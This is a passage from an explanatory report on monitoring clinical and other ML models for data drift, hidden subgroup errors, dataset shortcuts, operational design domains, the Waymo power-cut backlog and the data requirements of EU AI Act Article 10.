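3. For each input, such as pulse, find the largest gap between the two samples in the share of patients below any given value. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
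4. Raise a warning if chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

If 30% of the old patients and 45% of the new ones have a pulse below 80, and the gap is smaller at every other value, the statistic is 0.15. With 500 patients in each sample, chance produces a gap above 0.086 only one time in twenty, so the hospital gets a warning. With 50 in each, the limit is 0.27 and the same gap triggers no warning. Version 2 has 66 inputs, so testing each of them at the one-in-twenty level would produce about three false warnings a month even if nothing had changed. A higher limit prevents most of these but also misses more real changes.

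With large samples, the test picks up differences that don't matter. In Wong and colleagues' data, women accounted for 54.7% of encounters at Michigan and 56.6% at MetroHealth. With 136,460 encounters, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 100 million samples. But Tuttle and colleagues found the same AUROC, 0.86, for men and women, so this difference is unlikely to affect the ranking.

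Testing inputs separately also misses changes in how they combine. If the share of patients with a fever and the share with low blood pressure each stay at 10%, neither test will give a warning, even if the share with both rises from 1% to 8%.

A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones can detect such combinations. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 cases of each kind and keeps half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should get about 500 of the 1,000 test cases right, give or take 16. If it gets 560 right, the two groups almost certainly differ, and the inputs the classifier relied on show where to look for the difference.

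Such a classifier can be very sensitive. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) trained networks to work out facts about skin photographs from the pictures alone. Their network predicted the year of collection with an F1 score of 0.95 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect), even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. A monitor like this could raise a warning every time a clinic bought a new camera. It also measures only how different the cases are, so it can't show whether the model's accuracy has suffered.

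### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Other methods try to estimate the accuracy itself. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, its average confidence in its answers equals the share it gets right. A hospital could therefore average the model's confidence over this month's patients to estimate its accuracy without waiting for outcomes. This doesn't work with the raw scores of Epic's version 2, because a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk.

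A variant doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model was right on 90% of the old cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded, say 0.62. If only 83% of the new cases exceed 0.62, she estimates that the model is now right 83% of the time. The estimate is good if confidence falls along with accuracy, but it will be too high if the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of patient.

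For an alarm, a hospital can try to work out the base rate from how often the alarm goes off. If f is the share of patients without sepsis who set it off, the overall alarm rate a is s × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives:

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

The formula can be tested with the published results for version 1. In the 2021 test at Michigan, a threshold of 6 caught 33% of septic inpatients and gave false alarms for 17% of the others. In Houston, the alert appeared in 4.9% of emergency visits at the same threshold. With Michigan's figures for s and f, the formula gives the share of Houston's patients with sepsis as (4.9 − 17)/(33 − 17), or −76%, while the true share was 3.7%.

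The formula assumes label shift, which means that septic patients look the same in both places, and so do patients without sepsis. But in Houston, only 3.5% of patients without sepsis set off the alarm. Many were walk-in patients, who are much less ill than Michigan's inpatients. Staff in Houston also saw the alert only if they opened the patient's record, which lowered the count. An impossible answer at least shows that the assumption is wrong. If the alarm had gone off for 18% of Houston's patients, the formula would have given a believable 6%, and the hospital would have had no reason to doubt it.

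### Why a changed outcome leaves no trace in the inputs

All these methods use only the inputs and the scores that the model calculates from them. Both can stay exactly the same under concept shift, as when a new virus makes familiar readings more dangerous. A monitor must then give the same estimate of accuracy before and after the change, even if the true accuracy has dropped. A better algorithm or data from more patients won't help, because nothing in the inputs or scores distinguishes the two periods.

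Dutta and colleagues' silent trial provides a real example. They compared one set of scores with three standard definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients and scores are the same in every row, and only the label changes. An estimate made without labels would be the same for all three definitions, so it could match at most one of these AUROCs. If a hospital switched from one definition to another, monitoring the model's inputs would not reveal the change.

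The hospital therefore needs new labels, but not for every patient. It can have a doctor review 100 randomly chosen alarms. If 20% of alarms used to be correct, finding 10 or fewer correct ones would be strong evidence of a change, since chance would produce that result only about 0.6% of the time. Finding missed cases takes much more work. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, about 1.5% of the patients below the threshold had sepsis, so a reviewer could expect to find only about 15 cases in 1,000 of those patients' records.

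Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week for nearly six months and found no drift. They had about 240 septic encounters a week. A small hospital with five a week would need most of a year to collect that many, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay a loan.

### Groups hidden by the average

An overall score can stay steady while the model performs poorly for a particular group. Tuttle and colleagues' results show how much performance can vary by age.

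| Age | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 99.2% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 91.1% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67.8% |

Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the encounters but about 60% of the patients with false alarms. This disparity can't be seen in the overall AUROC, which was 0.86.

The average can also look good because it includes many easy cases. In Dutta and colleagues' trial, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up three-quarters of the Sepsis-3 cases, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The department matters for individual measurements as well. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model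 Performance* found that 95.1% of clinical variables were significantly linked to sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% in its intensive-care unit. (Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so the real contrast may be smaller.)

Researchers choose groups like these because they already suspect them. A program can search more widely:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes and mark those the model got wrong.
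2. Try splitting the cases by every recorded fact, and by combinations of facts, and keep the groups with the highest error rates.
3. Test those groups again on cases that played no part in the search.
4. Ask a clinician what the cases in each remaining group have in common.

For pictures, which may have few recorded facts, the program can group cases by the numbers inside the network instead.

The third step is essential. With twenty yes-or-no facts, there are 760 groups defined by two facts each. If the model were equally good for all of them, about 38 would still look significantly different at the usual 5% level. The problem is worst in small groups. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.04 for women admitted through the maternity service, but only one of the group's 1,397 encounters counted as sepsis under the surveillance definition. A program that sorted groups from worst to best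 AUROC would still put this group first. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the group also had one case, and the AUROC was 0.80.

A search cannot find a group that is missing from the labelled cases, and it can find a group defined by an unrecorded fact only if that group leaves some trace in the data.

### People who look for confident errors

A person can bring in facts that the record leaves out. In some reviews, people therefore look for cases where the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, since nobody will double-check those in daily use. The reviewers get access to the model and its scores, choose or invent cases they think will produce such errors, and explain each error they find. The developer then looks for other cases where the model fails for the same reason.

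Reading records at random is a slow way to find such errors. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 399 septic patients never reached the threshold of 25 before sepsis began, and a reader would have to check about 70 low-scoring records to find one of them. A nurse who knows that elderly patients with infections often have no fever could start with those patients and might find errors much faster. But the hospital would still need a random sample to estimate how common the errors are, because she chose cases where errors were likely.

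People can also find errors in the labels. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and decided when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before sepsis began according to the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that always gave two hours' warning of Sepsis-3 onset would therefore be five hours late by the clinicians' standard, but a program that checked its predictions against Sepsis-3 labels would count them as successes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study used only eight cases.

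### Checking the data before training

Some flaws are easier to find in the data than in the finished model. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) reports on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The article describes skin photographs from two clinics, one of which mainly saw patients at high risk of cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly put a ruler in the picture. A model trained on the photographs could learn to treat the camera or the ruler as a sign of cancer.

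Drenkow and colleagues built G-AUDIT to find recorded facts that could become shortcuts. For each fact, such as the clinic or the patient's age, the tool calculates two numbers.

Utility measures how much the fact reveals about the label. It is H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the fact is known. A coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of photographs, and 50% of one clinic's and 10% of the other's show cancer. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty from 0.88 bits to 0.73, so the utility is 0.15. If both clinics had the same cancer rate, it would be zero. (The published scores also include a correction for the number of categories.)

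Detectability measures how well a model can work out the fact from the input. The tool trains a network to predict the clinic from the photograph and tests it on photographs it hasn't seen. A fact is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both measures, because a model can't exploit a difference between clinics if it can't tell them apart.

The researchers ran the tool on a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs, leaving out those with missing facts.

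| Recorded fact | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size have nothing to do with cancer, but they can reveal which clinic or camera a picture came from. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour didn't help predict the label in this collection. The collection may still have too few photographs of dark skin, and a model trained on it may work better for some people than for others.

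To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the photographs that was about as informative as the year. They trained a model on the marked photographs, then tested it on photographs in which the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because real differences between clinics are rarely so easy to detect or so perfectly reversed.

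They also audited 34,386 intensive-care records for a model that predicts death. Many of the most detectable facts were missing measurements, such as a patient's temperature. A model can learn from which tests the staff skipped, so it may be less reliable in a hospital with different habits. Other highly detectable facts, including the use of a ventilator, may be good predictors. The tool doesn't separate useful signs from shortcuts, so a clinician has to review the list.

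G-AUDIT can rank only facts that somebody recorded. If nobody noted which photographs contain a ruler, the ruler won't be on the list, although the clinic that used it might be. The audit also covers only the data set it is given. If a third clinic starts photographing moles with a phone, the developer has to test the model on those pictures and wait for the biopsy results.

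## Limiting use to the conditions the data cover, and what the law requires

Until those results arrive, the developer can stop the model from scoring pictures taken with a phone. Engineers often deal with incomplete data this way. They list the conditions in which a system may operate, show that the data cover them, and give the system a safe fallback for all other conditions. The data then have to be complete only for the listed conditions.

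### A written list of conditions

Makers of automated vehicles call this list an operational design domain. An imaginary driverless taxi might have this one.

| Condition | Where the taxi may drive | How it checks | What it does otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped streets in one city | Satellite position | Refuses the trip |
| Weather | Dry or light rain | Cameras and forecasts | Parks at the next safe place |
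| Road surface | No snow or ice | Temperature and wheel slip | Parks at the next safe place |
| Traffic lights | Working, or dark | Cameras | Asks a remote helper if in doubt |

Restricting a system to certain conditions works only if the system can detect whether those conditions hold. A car that can't detect black ice will drive on it, even if ice is outside its permitted conditions. The system also needs a fallback it can carry out when the conditions no longer hold, but a driverless taxi in a tunnel may have nowhere safe to park.

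The imaginary hospital could write a similar list for its triage model, limiting it to adults who arrive at this emergency department and have had their pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level measured in the last 15 minutes. When the two-year-old with a fever arrives, the program would call a nurse instead of giving a score. It would still score the man who is grey and sweating, because he meets every condition.

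### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, deals with harm that happens even when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still be blinded by low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain on a mapped street | Low sun hides a red light |
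| Unknown | A strange vehicle that the car would avoid anyway | A combination nobody has thought of, in which the car would crash |

Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the car or by excluding the conditions involved from its operational design domain. They look for unknown ones with test drives, simulations and reports from cars in use. The standard treats this work as complete enough when there is a sound argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, even if some unknown dangers remain. But nobody can list the unknown dangers, so the argument depends on statistics such as the rule of three, which hold only while conditions stay the same.

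### Adding probabilities to the list

A list of conditions also leaves out how often each one occurs, which affects test results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% when the numbers are reversed, although a count of covered combinations would be the same for both sets.

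Wiesbrock's proposal, published in September 2026, is to attach probabilities to the operational design domain:

1. Engineers list what the system can encounter and the forms it can take.
2. They state how often each form occurs on its own.
3. They describe how the conditions depend on each other, for example that it is warmer in summer than in winter.
4. An algorithm works out probabilities for the combinations that fit all of this.
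5. The engineers draw test cases from those probabilities, or compare the training data with them.

Suppose 30% of a railway's journeys are in the dark, and it rains on 15% of those. Then 4.5% of all journeys are in both rain and darkness, so a representative set of 20,000 training pictures would include about 900 of rain at night. If the set has only 90, the engineers know it needs about 810 more.

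Training data don't always have to match these proportions. A danger that occurs on one journey in a million would probably not appear in 20,000 pictures, so a developer may want to add hundreds of examples and correct the test results by weighting. Weather records can supply the probability of rain, but nobody has good figures for every object that might fall on a track, and anything the engineers leave off the list gets no probability. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains, which encounter fewer unexpected events than cars in a city. The dependencies are probably the hardest part to get right, as a power cut in San Francisco showed.

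### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, the power failed in nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send staff a request to confirm that a choice is safe. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks early on as a precaution, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts.

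Such a backlog can grow quickly even when every car and every helper does what the company planned. Suppose 20 helpers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. Nobody waits long if 10 requests arrive each minute, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, a car that asks for help has 600 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes.

The company had therefore covered a single dark light but not hundreds at the same time. A list that describes one car at one junction doesn't include that case. Probabilities wouldn't have helped if the engineers had treated the lights as independent. If each of 1,000 lights is dark for one hour in 10,000 and they fail independently, it is practically impossible for 300 to be dark together. But one failed substation can darken 300 lights at once, and an engineer has to know that the lights share a power supply to include this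 in the model.

As the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the conditions were "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that account for overwhelmed remote helpers and automated cars blocking the road. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which is hard for a company to solve if it treats each car separately. He speculates about other possible causes, including lost wireless connections and a poor system for sorting requests.

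During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over. It has since begun giving them information about regional outages so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. Dropping some of the checks with helpers adds little risk if the helpers almost always agreed with the car, but more if they sometimes prevented a crash. Waymo's account does not include the number of requests or how often a helper overruled a car.

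A list of conditions can include a limit on scale. The imaginary taxi company could stop accepting trips whenever more than 100 cars are waiting for help. That rule would work in a power cut, an earthquake or a street festival, so the company wouldn't have to predict which one would happen. The company would still need a safe place to put the cars already on the road.

### Limiting what a system may do

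A developer can also restrict the system's actions instead of the situations in which it is used. For example, a health service might let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would review its work less closely as it handled more cases.

| Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription |
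| 101 to 500 | Checks every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The short list limits the harm even when a patient is unlike any in the AI's training data. A cream may irritate the skin, whereas isotretinoin, a strong acne drug taken as a capsule, can cause severe birth defects. But the list doesn't help a patient whose spots aren't acne and who needs a different treatment.

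The staged review should catch common mistakes but could miss rare ones. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error suggest an error rate below 3%, and 500 suggest one below 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 has about a 22% chance of appearing among the first 500. If the physician sees only what the patient told the AI, the review will also miss anything the patient left out.

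### Tracing a gap in the data to a clinician's decision

Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of high blood pressure. Their patient data from Bradford, England, had more than 42,000 rows and over 14,000 variables. A typical variable was missing more than half its values, because clinics recorded different things and patients missed appointments.

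The researchers narrowed the data to 20 frequently recorded facts and looked at filling the empty cells with values that another program predicts. Filling cells this way can introduce new bias. It also can't replace a group of patients who are absent altogether, or correct an entry that is plausible but wrong.

They therefore used Hazops, a method from the chemical industry, to trace how flaws in the data could affect the clinician's decision. In Hazops, engineers apply words such as "more", "less" and "early" to each part of a process and ask what could go wrong. For this model, "less" might lead someone to ask what happens if there are few records of patients under 40. The model might wrongly rate a young patient as low-risk, the clinician might prescribe nothing, and the patient might later have a heart attack or a stroke. "More" might draw attention to patients with many years of visits,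 whose rows could count too heavily. A false high-risk rating can also do harm, because blood pressure drugs have side effects ranging from a cough to dangerous swelling.

Each chain can be broken in several places. The developer can select the data differently or test the weak group separately, and the screen can show the clinician the reasons for a prediction. It could also warn her that the training data contained few patients like this one. This is more useful than a general reminder that the model makes mistakes, because it helps her judge when to rely on her own judgement. But Ryan Conmy and colleagues considered it infeasible to calculate each patient's chance of a wrong prediction. Their method reduces the risk at each stage but does not show that it has fallen below a stated level.

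### Whether a person can fill the gap

All these arrangements rely on a person at some point. That person can help only if she knows something the model doesn't, notices that it matters, and has time to act.

Even people with the right knowledge may stop using it once a program has given them an answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%. The experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the size of the effect could differ in a hospital.

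Watching a system that rarely fails is harder still. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Ryan Conmy and colleagues note that the software did not consistently recognise the bicycle from the side. US accident investigators found that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was there to take over if the software failed, was looking at her phone.

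The triage nurse is in a better position. The program refers a particular patient to her, and she can look at him, ask questions and take another reading, which adds information the model didn't have. A reviewer who sees only the form the model used and the model's answer has much less to add.

Military decision-support systems help commanders identify targets or decide whether to fire, and the people involved may lack the same knowledge that the systems lack. Realistic data are scarce because major wars are rare and differ from one another, and opponents hide their equipment and change their tactics. Labels are scarce too, since an army may never learn who was in a building it hit. Exercises and simulations provide more cases, but these reflect what their designers expected, and an opponent has good reason to create conditions the designers left out.

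In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system's criteria for identifying these missiles were based on the types found worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on generic threats and covered too little about recognising false alarms. Patriot used written rules rather than machine learning, but a model that learned from generic examples could fail in the same way, and so could a crew that trained on them.

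### What Article 10 asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these precautions for high-risk systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. It exempts purely military systems, and driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be "free of errors and complete", but only "to the best extent possible". All these requirements depend on the system's "intended purpose".

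Other parts of the article deal with particular gaps.

| Provision | What the developer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(d) | State what the data are supposed to measure | Cost of care stands in for illness |
| 10(2)(f) | Look for harmful bias, especially where outputs affect later inputs | A bank's model rejects people, who then never appear in its loan records |
| 10(2)(h) | Identify gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them | The hospital has no records of children |
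| 10(4) | Allow for the setting in which people will use the system | Most patients in a retirement town are over 65 |

Under the law, then, data can be complete only for a purpose. A developer may also combine data sets to meet the requirements, so the hospital could add children's records from elsewhere. The Act's introduction, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the same words to labels. For systems that don't learn from data, such as a modern MYCIN, the requirements apply only to the test data.

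In the article, "representative" could mean that the data are a miniature of the population or that they cover every group well. "Complete" could mean that no cells are empty, that no kind of patient is missing, or that the form records every fact that matters. The article's reference to the purpose supports the broader readings, but it gives no number that a developer could test against.

The phrase "to the best extent possible" comes after "sufficiently representative", so it most naturally reads as softening only the requirements on errors and completeness. A developer who tried hard but failed to get children's records could still break the law by selling the model for use on children. The easiest solution is to change the intended purpose to adults only. Article 10 therefore gives developers a reason to write something like an operational design domain. Limiting use to adults protects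 children from a model trained without children's data, as long as the hospital respects the limit, but it also leaves them without whatever help a better model could give.

### Dates and missing definitions

None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026.

| Systems | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
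| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 (unchanged) |

Other systems on the market before the rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit model for years without meeting Article 10.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A system that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards will largely determine what "representative" and "complete" mean in practice. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then agreed to skip the final formal vote on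 drafts that do well in a public consultation. The first official standard appeared in October 2026, but it covers quality management.

The data standard, prEN 18284, is still in development. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, the standard will define ways to measure representativeness and completeness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists a separate draft on bias. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), James Davenport, who convenes the group responsible for the data standard, asked for outside help with measures of bias and the governance of data sets.

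According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission first proposed to start the rules only once standards or similar tools were available, or by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. The final law fixes the dates, so developers may have to comply before anyone has defined its terms. Even a finished standard can set a method for counting missing values or comparing age groups, but a hospital can't learn from it that its triage form needs a field for skin colour.

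### Cleared devices and patient outcomes

A data set can satisfy Article 10 even if no one knows whether the finished system helps people. US experience with medical devices suggests that few makers find out. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications about all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share |
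|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials in several hospitals, and a clearance route that lets makers compare a new device with one already on the market. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, often with small groups of similar patients.

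The count may miss some evidence, because a hospital can test a device without registering the trial or naming the product. Some devices also need no such trial. For example, if a program only outlines an organ on a scan, a radiologist can check the outline directly. But a device that changes who gets treated needs a trial that measures patient outcomes, because a model like the one in van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example can score better while more patients die.
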